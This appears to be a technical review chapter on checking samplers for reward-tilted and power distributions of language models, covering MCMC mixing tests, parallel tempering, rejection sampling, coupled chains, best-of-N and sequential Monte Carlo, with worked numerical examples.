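Dorman and colleagues required an overlap of at least 0.03 between neighbouring tilts, a cut-off they took from work on molecular simulation, and their ladder met it. Sufficient overlap supports combining the samples into one estimate if the samples at each tilt are sound, but it doesn't test whether they are.

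Comparing half-length runs with full ones revealed more. Most estimated probabilities changed little, but for some of the rarest scores the change was nearly as large as the estimate itself. Dorman and colleagues concluded that these estimates were probably of the right order of magnitude and that longer chains would improve them more than extra chains. Their confidence intervals come from resampling whole chains, which captures differences between chains but cannot account for kinds of response that no chain found.

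They also drew more than 4 million completions directly from the model. These allow a comparison that doesn't depend on any Markov chain, but only for scores common enough to appear among them.

They proposed parallel tempering for the stuck chains but did not run it. With gradual tilting alone, a strongly tilted chain cannot return to a weaker tilt.

### An audit of samplers for the power distribution

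Talwar and colleagues examined samplers that target the power distribution, mostly with α = 4. They ran Metropolis–Hastings chains for 400 steps and compared them with a greedy hill climber, which uses the acceptance rule without the correction for how the program proposes text. As α increased, the chains behaved more like the hill climber. Nearly all the proposals they accepted had higher probability under the base model, and their trace plots went flat.

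A flat trace can come from a correct chain as well as a trapped one. At a high power, the target may put nearly all its probability on a few responses, so a correct chain would seldom move. Starting chains from different responses would help tell the two apart, because trapped chains would settle on different responses.

The evidence against the particle sampler is stronger. Power-SMC, a form of sequential Monte Carlo, generates 64 responses and gives each a weight. Its effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which equals 64 when all the weights are equal and 1 when one response has all the weight. This fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens. The program then copied responses according to their weights, and by the end all the responses descended from only six distinct beginnings.

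Talwar and colleagues also varied α, a useful check for any tilted target. The exact target's mean reward rises with the tilt, so a sampler's output should shift too. On the one problem they plotted, Power-SMC's log-probabilities barely moved between α = 1.5 and α = 4. A sampler that fails this check has a problem, but a hill climber could pass it without sampling from the target.

They then replaced the weighted copying with a simpler best-of-N variant, which generates 16 responses at a low token temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps and duplicates the four most probable. This variant is not designed to sample from the power distribution. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, then on GPQA.

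| Model | Low token temperature | Power-SMC | Best-of-N variant | Fine-tuned towards the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 63.1 / 31.4 | 70.6 / 31.9 | 70.0 / 29.7 | did not converge |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 75.4 / 35.1 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 78.4 / 41.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, instruction-tuned | 41.7 / 29.4 | 46.6 / 28.0 | 45.6 / 26.5 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

On MATH500, the variant recovered 80 to 100 per cent of Power-SMC's gain over sampling at a low token temperature, so selecting probable text explains most of the gain on mathematics. On GPQA, Power-SMC gained little over low-temperature sampling, and the variant scored below both for all three models, but ordinary best-of-N, ranked by average log-probability per token, scored slightly above Power-SMC.

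The last column tests whether a closer approximation to the target would do better. Talwar and colleagues trained a small add-on to each model with a method they call Power-RLOO, which minimises KL(q ‖ π) − log Z, where q is the trained model's distribution and π is the power distribution. The trained model generates at token temperature 1/α, so the add-on only has to learn the correction for what can follow each token. They raised α in stages from 1.5 to 4 during training.

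The fine-tuned model had the best score on both benchmarks for the instruction-tuned Qwen model, but for Phi it scored three points below Power-SMC on MATH500. For the base Qwen model, training collapsed towards very short answers. Talwar and colleagues attribute this to the target itself, because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities and so tends to be higher for shorter responses. The other samplers, they argue, avoided the problem because they never got close to the target.

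Since Z is unknown, the loss can show which of two models is closer to the target in this KL divergence, but not how far away either is. Missing a mode also adds little to the divergence. In the A-and-B example, a model that never wrote B but otherwise matched the target's proportions would have a divergence of −log 0.404, or about 0.9. Training samples come from the model itself, so if it never writes B, it never trains on an example of B. The fine-tuned model may well be closer to the target than Power-SMC, and its log-probabilities did shift with α as they should, but neither result shows that it covers every mode.

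The audit covers single Metropolis–Hastings chains, particle samplers, and a method that estimates continuations by generating them. It doesn't include parallel tempering or any other tempered sampler, so its evidence of hill climbing and collapsing particle populations doesn't settle how well parallel tempering would work. But if the preference for short answers comes from the power distribution, as Talwar and colleagues argue, a tempered sampler that worked better would show it more clearly.

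## Can mixing be proved, or only fail to be refuted?

We can prove that some chains have mixed, but probably no efficient test works for every chain. Language models make one kind of proof easier because they supply exact draws from the base distribution. If the reward also has a known maximum, we can use those draws to bound the error of a simple chain. We can also use them to produce exact samples, usually with less computation, so the proof is practical mainly for problems that don't need tempering.

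### Why there is no general test

In *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010) consider a tester with much more information than the usual convergence checks have. The tester receives the program that computes the chain's next state from its present state and some random bits, along with the starting state, a time t and a correct upper bound t_max on the mixing time. It must answer yes if the chain is within total variation distance 1/4 − δ of its target by step t, and no if the distance is still above 1/4 + δ at step ct. Either answer is acceptable in between. The tester's running time may grow polynomially with t_max, so it can run the chain to convergence many times.

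Even so, the problem is SZK-hard when c is below (t_max/4t) ln(2/(1 + 4δ)). It is then at least as hard as deciding whether two programs that print random strings have nearly the same output distribution or very different ones, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for that. With t = 100, t_max = 10,000 and δ = 1/8, c can be as high as about 7, so the hard cases include distinguishing chains that converge by step 100 from chains that have not converged by step 700.

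The proof turns the two programs into a chain whose state is a string together with a number from 1 to m. Each step replaces the string with a fresh output of the first program if the number is 1, or of the second if it is 2, and otherwise keeps the string. It then draws a new number at random. The chain starts with the number 1, and in its target distribution the string is equally likely to come from either program. If the programs have the same output distribution, the chain reaches its target in one step. If their outputs never coincide, the distance from the target after t steps is ½(1 − 2/m)^(t−1), which for m = 1,000 is still 0.41 after 100 steps. A convergence test would therefore also distinguish these two cases.

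Testing convergence from the worst starting state is harder still. It is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as confirming that a logical formula has no solution, when c is below ½(3/4 − δ)√(t_max/(t²n³)) for states of n bits. The proof uses a chain that flips one bit at a time and tends to stay at any string that satisfies the formula. With 100 bits and one of the settings that the proof allows, the chain leaves such a string about once in 10,000 steps. The string holds a negligible share of the target distribution, so the chain is slow only if it starts there or, very rarely, reaches it from elsewhere. If the tester has no bound on the mixing time and t can be exponentially large, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

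In the worst-start version, a failure to converge can be proved in a way that is easy to check. An assistant with unlimited computing power names two starting states. The checker secretly picks one at random, runs the chain from it for t steps and shows the assistant only the final state. If the two possible final distributions are a distance D apart, the best guess at the starting state is right with probability (1 + D)/2. An assistant who is right 90 per cent of the time has therefore shown that D is at least about 0.8, so at least one of the two distributions is still about 0.4 or more from the target. For text, a trained classifier could serve as the assistant. Convergence from every start has no comparable proof unless complexity classes that most researchers believe are different turn out to be the same.

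These theorems cover all programs at once. They don't rule out a proof for one language model, reward and prompt, but such a proof has to use some special property of that case.

### How much one run can show

Usually the only evidence of mixing is the run itself. In *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path*, Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári (2015) show that the run length needed to estimate the spectral gap depends on π_min, the target probability of the rarest state. For any b below 1/4 and any estimator that uses at most 1/(4b) steps, there is a two-state chain with a gap of at least 1/2 and π_min of at least b for which the estimate is off by at least 1/8 with probability at least 3/8.

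A pair of two-state chains shows the difficulty. Both move from state 1 to state 2 with probability 1/1,000 per step, but one returns with probability 1/2 per step and the other with probability 1/1,000,000. State 2 therefore holds 0.2 per cent of the first chain's target and 99.9 per cent of the second's. Under either chain, a 250-step run starting in state 1 has a 78 per cent chance of never leaving it, so a run that stays there can't be used to tell the chains apart. The program has to visit state 2 before it can estimate that state's share of the target.

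Hsu and colleagues prove that for a chain with d states and a gap of γ, a run may need on the order of d log(d)/γ steps, even if the target is nearly uniform. That is about log(d)/γ visits to each state on average. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses, so no run can visit each of them even once.

Hsu and colleagues also give the first procedure that computes a confidence interval for the mixing time from a single run alone. The interval narrows roughly as one over the square root of the run's length. A longer version of the work, *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2017), reduces the run length needed for a good estimate of the gap from order 1/(π_min γ³) to order 1/(π_min γ), ignoring logarithmic factors. It does this by analysing only every a-th state, for a suitable a.

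Merging responses into groups would help if the designer knew the right groups. In the A-and-B example with whole-response redraws, the probability of moving to a group depends only on the current group, so the chain effectively has three states. For this three-state chain, 1/(π_min γ) is about 3,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the designer has to list B as a possible state in advance, and an unsuccessful run won't reveal B.

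Even if we knew the spectral gap γ exactly, the mixing time for long text could still fall anywhere in a wide range. The standard upper bound on the mixing time is ln(4/π_min)/γ, and for responses of 1,000 tokens the logarithm is at least 10,800. These results also assume that the chain is reversible, but a complete round of tempering generally isn't, even when each move within it is.

A program can restart a text sampler from any response, which is an advantage over a chain that can only be observed. Hsu and colleagues point out that such restarts make mixing efficiently testable. But efficiency here is relative to the number of states, and text has too many for the test to be practical.

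### The convergence theorem for tempering

The convergence theorem of Theodoropoulos and colleagues also covers the whole ladder. After N rounds, the ladder's distance from the joint target is at most (1 − ε)^N, and the cold rung's distance from its own target is no larger. For K replicas, ε is the product of K single-chain values, one for each rung. Each value is the probability of a complete rewrite times the smallest ratio of proposal probability to target probability.

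If the program chooses the cut uniformly from T positions, the chance of a complete rewrite is 1/T on each rung, so ε includes a factor of T^(−K). With T = 1,000 and K = 4, this factor is 10⁻¹². Even if complete rewrites followed each rung's target perfectly, the bound after 20 rounds would be 0.99999999998, and reducing it to 0.01 would take 4.6 trillion rounds. So Theodoropoulos and colleagues claim only that the method is exact in the limit, not that its error is small in a practical run.

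A single chain would need only about 4,600 steps under the same generous assumption, so each extra replica makes the bound a thousand times weaker. The weakening comes from the proof and is not evidence that tempering is slow. The proof relies only on rounds in which every replica rewrites its whole response at once. It uses the fact that swaps can't increase the distance, but doesn't count any reduction they produce.

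A designer can remove most of the T^(−K) factor by cutting at the first token half of the time, which replaces 10⁻¹² with 1/16, but the ratios between proposal and target remain. For the five-rung ladder in the A-and-B example, these ratios multiply to about 1 in 45 million if every move is a complete redraw from the base model. The bound then requires about 200 million rounds for an error of 0.01.

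*Uniform Ergodicity of Parallel Tempering With Efficient Local Exploration* (2024) instead bounds the total variation distance in terms of the communication barrier and the number of chains. It assumes efficient local exploration, which is roughly the independence between swaps that the round-trip formulas also require. In the A-and-B example, meeting this assumption would take thousands of local steps between swaps, because a cold replica seldom leaves B. Plots of successive rewards can reveal a violation, but only among responses that the replicas have visited.

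### Exact samples when the reward has a maximum

A language model offers something that most targets in physics and statistics do not, because a program can draw whole responses from p exactly, as often as it likes, and compute p(x) for each. Suppose also that no response has a reward above r_max. Rejection sampling can then keep each draw x with probability exp(λ(r(x) − r_max)), and each exact sample costs on average

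M = exp(λ r_max)/Z

draws. The program doesn't need to know Z or M, since it simply continues until it keeps a response.

The same quantity bounds the error of a chain that proposes a complete redraw at every step. From any current response x, the probability of moving to y is at least p(y) exp(λ(r(y) − r_max)), because r(x) can't exceed r_max. This lower bound equals π(y)/M, so each step behaves as if, with probability 1/M, it replaced the current response with an exact draw from the target. The probability that this hasn't happened after N steps is (1 − 1/M)^N, and the total variation distance from the target is at most this probability. The tempering theorem rests on the same argument, applied here to a single replica with no partial rewrites.

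In the A-and-B example, M = e⁸/5.00, or about 596, and the bound falls to 0.01 after about 2,750 steps. The chain needs about 2,440 steps when started from an ordinary answer, so the bound is nearly tight. The table repeats the calculation for other targets.

| Target | Average draws per exact sample | Steps for a certified error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Three responses with a soft safety penalty, λ = 1 | 2.3 | 9 |
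| Any reward between 0 and 1, λ = 2 | at most 7.4 | at most 32 |
| A-and-B example, λ = 1 | 596 | 2,750 |
| 100 letters with c banned | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Power distribution, α = 4, with 200 independent choices between tokens of probability 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |

Rejection sampling requires less compute than the certified chain in every row, and its samples are exact. Any compute budget large enough to certify the chain is therefore large enough to draw exact samples instead.

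The first row is encouraging for safety penalties. The reward in that example can't exceed zero, so M is 1/Z, where Z is the chance that a base-model response is inoffensive. A model that is inoffensive 90 per cent of the time needs only about 1.1 draws per exact sample, so that target doesn't require a Markov chain. The opposite target can require far more draws. Zhao and colleagues used rejection sampling to obtain stories that a classifier rated more than 99 per cent likely to be toxic, and found that it could take hundreds of thousands of draws from a small story model.

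Certifying the chain also requires an upper limit on M, which base-model draws can provide. If the program keeps 17 of 10,000 draws in the A-and-B example, a standard calculation gives M below about 920 with 95 per cent confidence. A chain of about 4,250 steps is then sufficient, but the designer already has 17 exact samples from the draws used to limit M.

Exact sampling depends on having the correct maximum. Suppose the designer of the A-and-B sampler has never seen B and assumes the maximum is 4. The program then keeps every A and B response it draws, so B makes up 2.6 per cent of the output instead of 60 per cent. The mistake is exposed only when the base model writes a response that scores above 4. For many learned reward models, nobody knows the true maximum. Clipping the reward at a chosen value ensures that no response scores above it, but the samples are then exact for the clipped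 reward, which may be a very different target.

For a power distribution, the reward log p(x) can't exceed zero, but zero is too loose a limit to be useful. At α = 4, a response with base probability e⁻²⁰⁰ would be kept with probability e⁻⁶⁰⁰. A useful limit requires the probability of the model's most likely response, which is hard to find. In the last row of the table, the designer is assumed to know this probability, but the computation required is still infeasible.

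### Bounding Z from both sides

Another approach is to bracket log Z between a lower and an upper estimate and use the gap to measure the sampler's error. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) developed this approach for statistical models, where Z measures how well a model explains its data.

The lower estimate of log Z is the logarithm of the average of exp(λ r(x)) over a finite number of draws x from the base model. The average has expected value Z, but its logarithm tends to be too low, and can be far too low if the draws miss a high-reward group. Whatever the reward, the logarithm exceeds log Z by more than b with probability less than e^(−b), so large overestimates are rare.

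An upper estimate of log Z requires showing that no probability has been missed. If x comes from the target, the expected value of exp(−λ r(x)) is 1/Z, so we can estimate log Z by averaging exp(−λ r(x)) over samples and taking the negative logarithm. This estimate tends to be too high, and it falls below log Z by more than b with probability less than e^(−b). This guarantee holds only if the samples come from the target.

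The A-and-B example shows what happens when they don't. A run that has never found B, but has the right proportions of ordinary answers and A, gives an "upper" estimate of 2.02. Base-model draws that miss B give a lower estimate that is also about 2.02. The two estimates agree closely, but the true Z is 5.00, so both are too low by a factor of about 2.5. Grosse and colleagues warn that approximate samples can fail in this way when the sampler misses an important mode.

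A single exact sample gives limited protection. With probability 0.40 it comes from outside B, and the upper estimate can again be about 2.02 or lower. This is consistent with the guarantee, since the estimate of log Z is then too low by 0.91 and e^(−0.91) is 0.40. With ten independent exact samples, the probability that all are outside B falls to about 1 in 9,000. Getting ten by rejection sampling takes about 6,000 draws in this example.

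Single jumps between the base model and the target give poor estimates when the two differ greatly. Annealed importance sampling takes many small steps instead:

1. Draw a response from the base model and set its weight to 1.
2. Raise the tilt from s to s′, and multiply the weight by exp((s′ − s) r(x)).
3. Take some Markov chain steps with the new tilt, and repeat until the tilt is λ.

The average final weight is Z, even if the chain mixes badly. Running the procedure backwards from an exact target sample, with the tilt decreasing to zero, estimates 1/Z. Both estimates converge to their true values as the number of intermediate tilts grows.

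The average gap between the two logarithms also limits the error of the responses that the forward run produces. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) shows that the gap is at least the sum of the KL divergences between the output distribution and the target in both directions, because ignoring a run's intermediate states can't increase a KL divergence. Applying Pinsker's inequality in both directions then shows that the total variation distance between the output distribution and the target is at most half the square root of the gap.

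A tight bound on the total variation distance requires a very small gap. Grosse and colleagues consider agreement to within 1 natural-log unit good enough for estimating log Z, but a gap of 1 guarantees only that the total variation distance is at most 0.5. Lowering that bound to 0.01 requires a gap of 0.0004, and the program also has to estimate the average gap precisely enough to confirm that it is that small.

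In one special case, exact target samples require no extra computation. If a program draws a model's hidden variables and then simulates data from them, the hidden variables are an exact sample from the posterior for those data. Zhao and colleagues apply this to text by generating 25 tokens with a language model and treating the first 15 as an exact sample of the openings that could precede the last 10. But this only provides samples for whichever ending the model happened to produce. For a prompt and reward chosen in advance, the designer generally has to use rejection sampling, which takes more computation.

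Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, apply the method to simulated data and add a protocol for checking whether the results are relevant to a real dataset. A version for text might measure a sampler's error at a weak tilt, where exact sampling is feasible, and then use the same settings at full tilt, but the measurement would be rigorous only at the weak tilt.

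Zhao and colleagues extended the two-sided bounds to language models by combining them with sequential Monte Carlo, and used the resulting estimates of log Z to measure how far several trained generators were from their targets. For one-star product reviews from GPT-2 Medium, a model from 2019, the closest generator had KL divergences of 0.55 and 0.47 in the two directions. These divergences measure closeness to a tilted target, which accuracy scores can't do, but they guarantee only that the total variation distance is at most about 0.5. On the task with fixed endings, the best divergences were 13.3 and 4.9.

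The gap directly certifies only the annealing run, not parallel tempering. But a trustworthy value of log Z can expose a bad tempering run. Adding up the mean reward along the ladder estimates log Z, because the mean reward is the slope of log Z along the ladder. A ladder that has missed B gives 0.70, while the true value is 1.61. Agreement between the two values would be weaker evidence than a mismatch, because errors on different rungs can cancel.

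### Pairs of chains that meet

Jacob, O'Leary and Atchadé (2017), in *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo with couplings*, use two copies of a chain to remove the error of a finite run. Let X and Y follow the same rule from the same starting distribution, with X one step ahead. They share random numbers in a way that lets them become equal, after which they stay together. If X at step τ first equals Y at step τ − 1, then

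h(X₀) + Σ [h(X_n) − h(Y_(n−1))], with the sum over n = 1, …, τ − 1,

is an unbiased estimate of the target average of h. Each term has the same mean as the change in h over one step of the chain, so the terms carry the average from its starting value to its limit. After the chains meet, every further term is zero. The method needs meeting times that are not too long on average, with sufficiently rare extremes. *Couplings for Multinomial Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2021) also gives a time-averaged version, which remains unbiased and varies less.

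An unbiased estimate can still be unreliable in a small number of runs. In the A-and-B example, suppose both chains consider the same redraw and use the same random number to accept or reject it. We estimate B's share by setting h to 1 for B and 0 otherwise. In about 997 pairs in 1,000, both chains start outside B, usually meet within a few dozen steps and give an estimate of 0. In about two pairs in 1,000, the leading chain is in B and the other isn't, and they take about 600 steps to meet, which gives an estimate of around 600. In about one pair in 1,000, the roles are reversed and the estimate is around −600. The average is 0.6, which is B's true share, but there is about a three in four chance that the first 100 pairs all give 0.

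*Estimating Convergence of Markov chains with L-Lag Couplings* (2019) turns meeting times into a bound on the distance to the target. The leading chain is now L steps ahead, and τ is the first step at which it equals the other chain's state L steps earlier. The total variation distance after t steps is at most the average of

max(0, ⌈(τ − L − t)/L⌉),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The average is over all possible pairs, and a program can only estimate it from the pairs it runs.

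The usefulness of the bound depends heavily on the lag. In the A-and-B example with L = 1, the true average at step 200 is about 1.3, which is a valid bound but a useless one, because the distance can't exceed 1. An estimate from 100 pairs will usually be close to 0, although the real distance is 0.43. With L = 2,000, the leading chain has time to find B in more than half of the pairs. The average at step 200 is then 0.43, the correct value, and 100 pairs are enough to estimate it. Running them takes over 200,000 proposals, enough to draw more than 300 exact samples by rejection. If B were a hundred times rarer, the lag would have to be about a hundred times longer, and the designer could not tell this from pairs that met quickly.

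The same work directly compares parallel tempering with a single chain on the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that each point up or down. *Double Happiness* (2020), which repeats the set-up, gives the grid as 32 by 32. Tempering used 12 chains and a lag of 20,000 steps, while the single chain, which changed one spin at a time, used a lag of a million steps and 500 pairs. The bound fell much faster for tempering and reached a plateau for the single chain. *Double Happiness* also tested a refined bound on this model, but it improved on the original only where both were above 1.

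Two chains of text meet only when their responses agree in every token. If the responses differ at the first token, the chains can meet only when the program rewrites both from the beginning and both chains accept. If the program chooses the cut point uniformly from 1,000 tokens, it proposes such a rewrite once in 1,000 steps on average. With tempering, two ladders must agree on every rung. The rungs can come to agree at different times, which is easier than the simultaneous rewrites in the tempering theorem, but a swap that only one ladder accepts can make them differ again.

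Coupling from the past, which James Propp and David Wilson introduced in 1996, produces an exact sample instead of a bound. In effect, it runs a chain from every possible state, starting N steps in the past and using the same random numbers for all of them. If the chains have all merged by the present, their common state is the sample. If not, the program starts further back and reuses the same random numbers for the steps it has already run. It must take the state at the present, because taking the state at the moment the chains merge would bias the result.

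Tracking a chain from every possible response is impossible, but it is unnecessary when each step redraws the whole response and the maximum reward r_max is known. If a chain would accept a proposal from a response with reward r_max, it would accept that proposal from any response, so all the chains merge. This happens with probability 1/M per step, so the latest merging step is on average M steps back, which equals the average number of proposals rejection sampling needs. No comparable shortcut is known for a general language model when each step keeps part of the response.

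### Making a sampler choose between two responses

Sourav Chakraborty and Kuldeep Meel's 2019 paper *On Testing of Uniform Samplers* proposed another kind of test, for programs that should return every solution of a logical formula with equal probability. A tester that uses only the program's output needs on the order of √N samples when there are N solutions, or about 10¹⁵ samples for 2¹⁰⁰ solutions. Their tester can also make conditional queries, which restrict the sampler to a chosen set of solutions.

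The tester takes one solution from the sampler under test and another from a trusted uniform sampler. It then changes the formula so that essentially only these two solutions remain, runs the sampler under test repeatedly, and checks whether it returns them equally often. If the sampler is far from uniform, there is a fair chance that it returns the first solution too often and the second too rarely. The number of samples needed depends on the tolerances and the required confidence, not on the number of solutions. The guarantee that a bad sampler fails assumes that changing the formula does not change the sampler's bias between the two solutions.

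We can compute π(y)/π(x) for any two responses from a tilted language model, which provides the information this comparison needs. The trusted sampler is harder to supply, because for an arbitrary prompt and reward it would again be rejection sampling, at M draws per response.

The assumption about restricted problems is a more serious obstacle. Let x be a response in A and y a response in B. A Metropolis–Hastings chain that may propose only x and y moves between them easily and returns them in the correct ratio. The sampler would therefore pass the test even if its unrestricted chain had never found B, because restricting the choices removes the search that made the chain slow. The alternative is to run the full sampler until it returns x or y, but it would almost never return either of two particular long responses.

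The query is better suited to finding a wrong acceptance rule. In the two-token model with α = 2, the power distribution makes "e" four times as likely as "a, then e". If the program restricts the truncating sampler to these two responses, the sampler soon returns only "e", so a short test would reveal the fault that the comparisons between chains missed.

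## Are other samplers for the same target easier to check?

Some are easier to check, but each has a limitation. Best-of-N has a known output distribution, but it isn't the tilted distribution. Sequential Monte Carlo and fine-tuning both target the tilted distribution and give estimates related to log Z, but those estimates can appear to converge even when a mode is missing. A random walk with backtracking has a proven mixing bound, but the bound relies on an assumption about unfinished responses that nobody can verify for a real model.

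### Best-of-N

Best-of-N draws N responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. Let F(x) be the probability that a base-model response scores at most r(x), and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly less. If no two responses have the same reward, the program returns x with probability

F(x)^N − F⁻(x)^N,

because all N draws must score at most r(x) and at least one must be x itself. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give this formula. It is exact for every N, so there is no question of convergence.

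The divergence from the base model is also nearly known. Give each response a rank u, the share of base-model responses that score lower. If every single response is rare, u is close to uniform under the base model, and the best of N draws has density N u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(N u^(N−1)) under that density. The average of log u is −1/N, so the result is

log N − (N − 1)/N.

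The formula gives 1.40 for N = 10 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers had used it as an equality. If the base model has two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula's error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. For long texts with δ = 10⁻¹² and N = 1,000, this bound is about two millionths.

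The output still differs from the tilted distribution, because best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards, while the tilt depends on their size. In the A-and-B example, raising B's reward from 8 to 80 would move almost all of the target's probability to B but leave best-of-N unchanged. With the original rewards, N = 907 gives B its correct 60 per cent, but A gets almost all of the remaining 40 per cent, when A and the ordinary answers should each get about 20. The total variation distance from the target is then 0.196, the smallest for any N.

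The identity for the KL-penalised objective in the first section also applies to best-of-N, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses it for long sequences. Rearranged, it gives

KL(best-of-N ‖ π) = KL(best-of-N ‖ p) − λ × (mean reward of the output) + log Z.

The formula above bounds the first term, and repeated runs measure the second. For N = 907, combining them gives an upper bound of 5.81 − 6.39 + 1.61 = 1.03, while the true value is 0.27. The calculation requires log Z or an upper bound on it.

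### Soft best-of-N

A small change gives best-of-N the right target. The program draws n responses and returns one of them at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ r(x)). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that

KL(π ‖ output) ≤ log(1 + c/n),

where c is the variance of exp(λ r(x)) under the base model, divided by Z². For rewards between 0 and 1, c is at most sinh²(λ/2), or 1.38 at λ = 2, so a hundred draws bring the divergence below 0.014.

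In the A-and-B example, c is 357, nearly all of it due to B. A designer who estimates c from draws that miss B gets about 13, so the estimate can be badly wrong even though the bound is sound. This table compares the methods when each may draw 800 whole responses.

| Method | Share of B | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 55% | 0.24 |
| Soft best-of-N | 39% | 0.21 |
| Single Markov chain started from an ordinary answer | 44% | 0.16 |
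| Rejection sampling, when it returns a response | 60% | 0 |

Rejection sampling returns a sample in 74 per cent of such runs. Soft best-of-N always returns one, but it needs about 15,000 draws to reduce the distance to 0.01, while an exact sample takes 596 draws on average.

The same paper states a lower bound of order 1/√n on the total variation distance, but this bound cannot be right in general. With two equally likely responses and a tilt that favours one three to one, the distance is about 0.19/n for large n.

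### Coverage, and a target that needs less of it

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how good the chosen response is under the true reward when only an imperfect reward model is available. Their main measure of coverage is the average of π(x)/p(x) over responses from the target distribution. For a tilted target this average equals 1 + c, so soft best-of-N depends on the same number. In the A-and-B example the average is 358, while the largest ratio is 596.

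Their bound on best-of-N's shortfall in true reward has one part that falls roughly as coverage divided by N and another that grows as ε√N, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on base-model responses. The second part grows because more draws give more chances to find a response that the reward model overrates. They also prove that this growth occurs on some problems. Increasing N to find a rare mode therefore also increases exposure to errors in the reward.

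Huang and colleagues' remedy is to change the target. They replace the KL penalty with a χ² penalty, which leads to

p(x) max(0, (r(x) − c₀)/β),

where the constant c₀ makes the probabilities add to one. The ratio to the base model now grows in proportion to the reward and not exponentially, so rejection sampling needs on the order of r_max/β draws, for rewards between 0 and r_max. The KL-penalised target can need exp(r_max/β).

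The new target takes less computation to sample largely because it favours high-reward answers less strongly. In the A-and-B example with β = 1, it gives B only 0.9 per cent, and rejection sampling needs about nine draws. Lowering β to 0.01 raises B's share to 43 per cent and removes ordinary answers altogether, but rejection sampling then needs 430 draws. Still, a designer who doesn't need the exponential form can choose a target that can be sampled exactly with a manageable number of draws.

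In tests on grade-school mathematics with Phi-3-Mini and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to the base model, while Huang and colleagues' method left it about the same. With the strongest reward model, both methods raised it by 12 to 13 per cent.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Soft best-of-N judges only finished responses. Sequential Monte Carlo also judges unfinished ones, using a twist ψ_t(s), which is an estimate of the value V of a partial response s with t tokens. It starts N empty responses, called particles, with weight 1 and ψ₀ = 1, and repeats these steps:

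1. Extend each partial response s by a token v from a proposal distribution q(v | s).
2. Multiply its weight by [p(v | s)/q(v | s)] × [ψ_t(s v)/ψ_(t−1)(s)]. At the last token, use exp(λ r(x)) in place of ψ_t.
3. If the weights have become too uneven, draw N replacements from the population in proportion to weight, with repeats allowed, and reset all weights to 1.

*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) runs the third step when the effective sample size falls below a chosen threshold. At the end, the program picks one response with probability proportional to its weight.

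If the base model proposes the tokens, the first ratio is 1. Without resampling, the twists then cancel along each response and its final weight is exp(λ r(x)), so the method reduces to soft best-of-N. Twists help only because resampling can copy a promising opening before the program generates the rest of the response.

In the staged version of the A-and-B example, a good opening has base probability 0.02 and true value 201, while an ordinary opening has value 1. With 800 particles and exact values, the program copies good openings until they make up about 80 per cent of the population, and its output is then within about 0.01 of the target. Soft best-of-N generates the same amount of text, but its output is 0.21 from the target.

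Weights collapse because each is a product of per-token factors. If each token adds an independent random amount with variance v to the logarithm of a weight, the variance after t tokens is vt. For roughly normal log-weights, the effective sample size of a population of N particles is then about N exp(−vt). With v = 0.01, that is 37 per cent of N after 100 tokens, but only 0.7 per cent after 500. Resampling evens out the weights by replacing light particles with copies of heavy ones, but this leaves fewer distinct openings, because copies can differ only in the tokens added after copying. This mechanism produces the collapse that Talwar and colleagues measured for the power distribution.

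### What the estimate of Z can and cannot show

The average weight between one resampling and the next estimates the factor by which the normalising constant has changed. Zhao and colleagues show that the product of these averages is an unbiased estimate of Z for any choice of twists.

As with coupled chains, an unbiased estimate can be far off in a typical run. Suppose the twist wrongly gives good openings a value of 0.01. With 800 particles, resampling then removes every good opening in about 85 per cent of runs, and each of those runs estimates Z at 0.98. The remaining runs average about 28, which brings the overall mean to the correct 5.00. Someone who ran the program five times would probably see at most one estimate that differed from the rest.

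The average of the logarithm of the estimate is a lower bound on log Z, so a higher value is better. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses this average to measure approximation quality for combinations of language models, finds that it levels off at around 10 to 25 particles, and chooses 10. Levelling off is weak evidence that the bound is tight. In the version of the A-and-B example where B is a hundred times rarer, the average for soft best-of-N rises only from 0.72 at 500 draws to 0.75 at 1,000, even though log Z is 1.61.

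Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a bound on the output itself. Let H be the number of steps and let C be the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any single next step. The total variation distance is at most

√(C/N) × (H + Σ √χ²_h), with the sum over h = 1, …, H − 1,

where χ²_h is the χ² divergence between the correct distribution of partial responses at step h and the one that the estimated values imply. With exact values, C = 2 and 16 chunks, the bound reaches 0.1 at about 51,000 particles. Learned values need more, and the designer must know both C and the divergences. Golowich and colleagues report KL divergences in their own experiments because estimating χ² would take too many samples.

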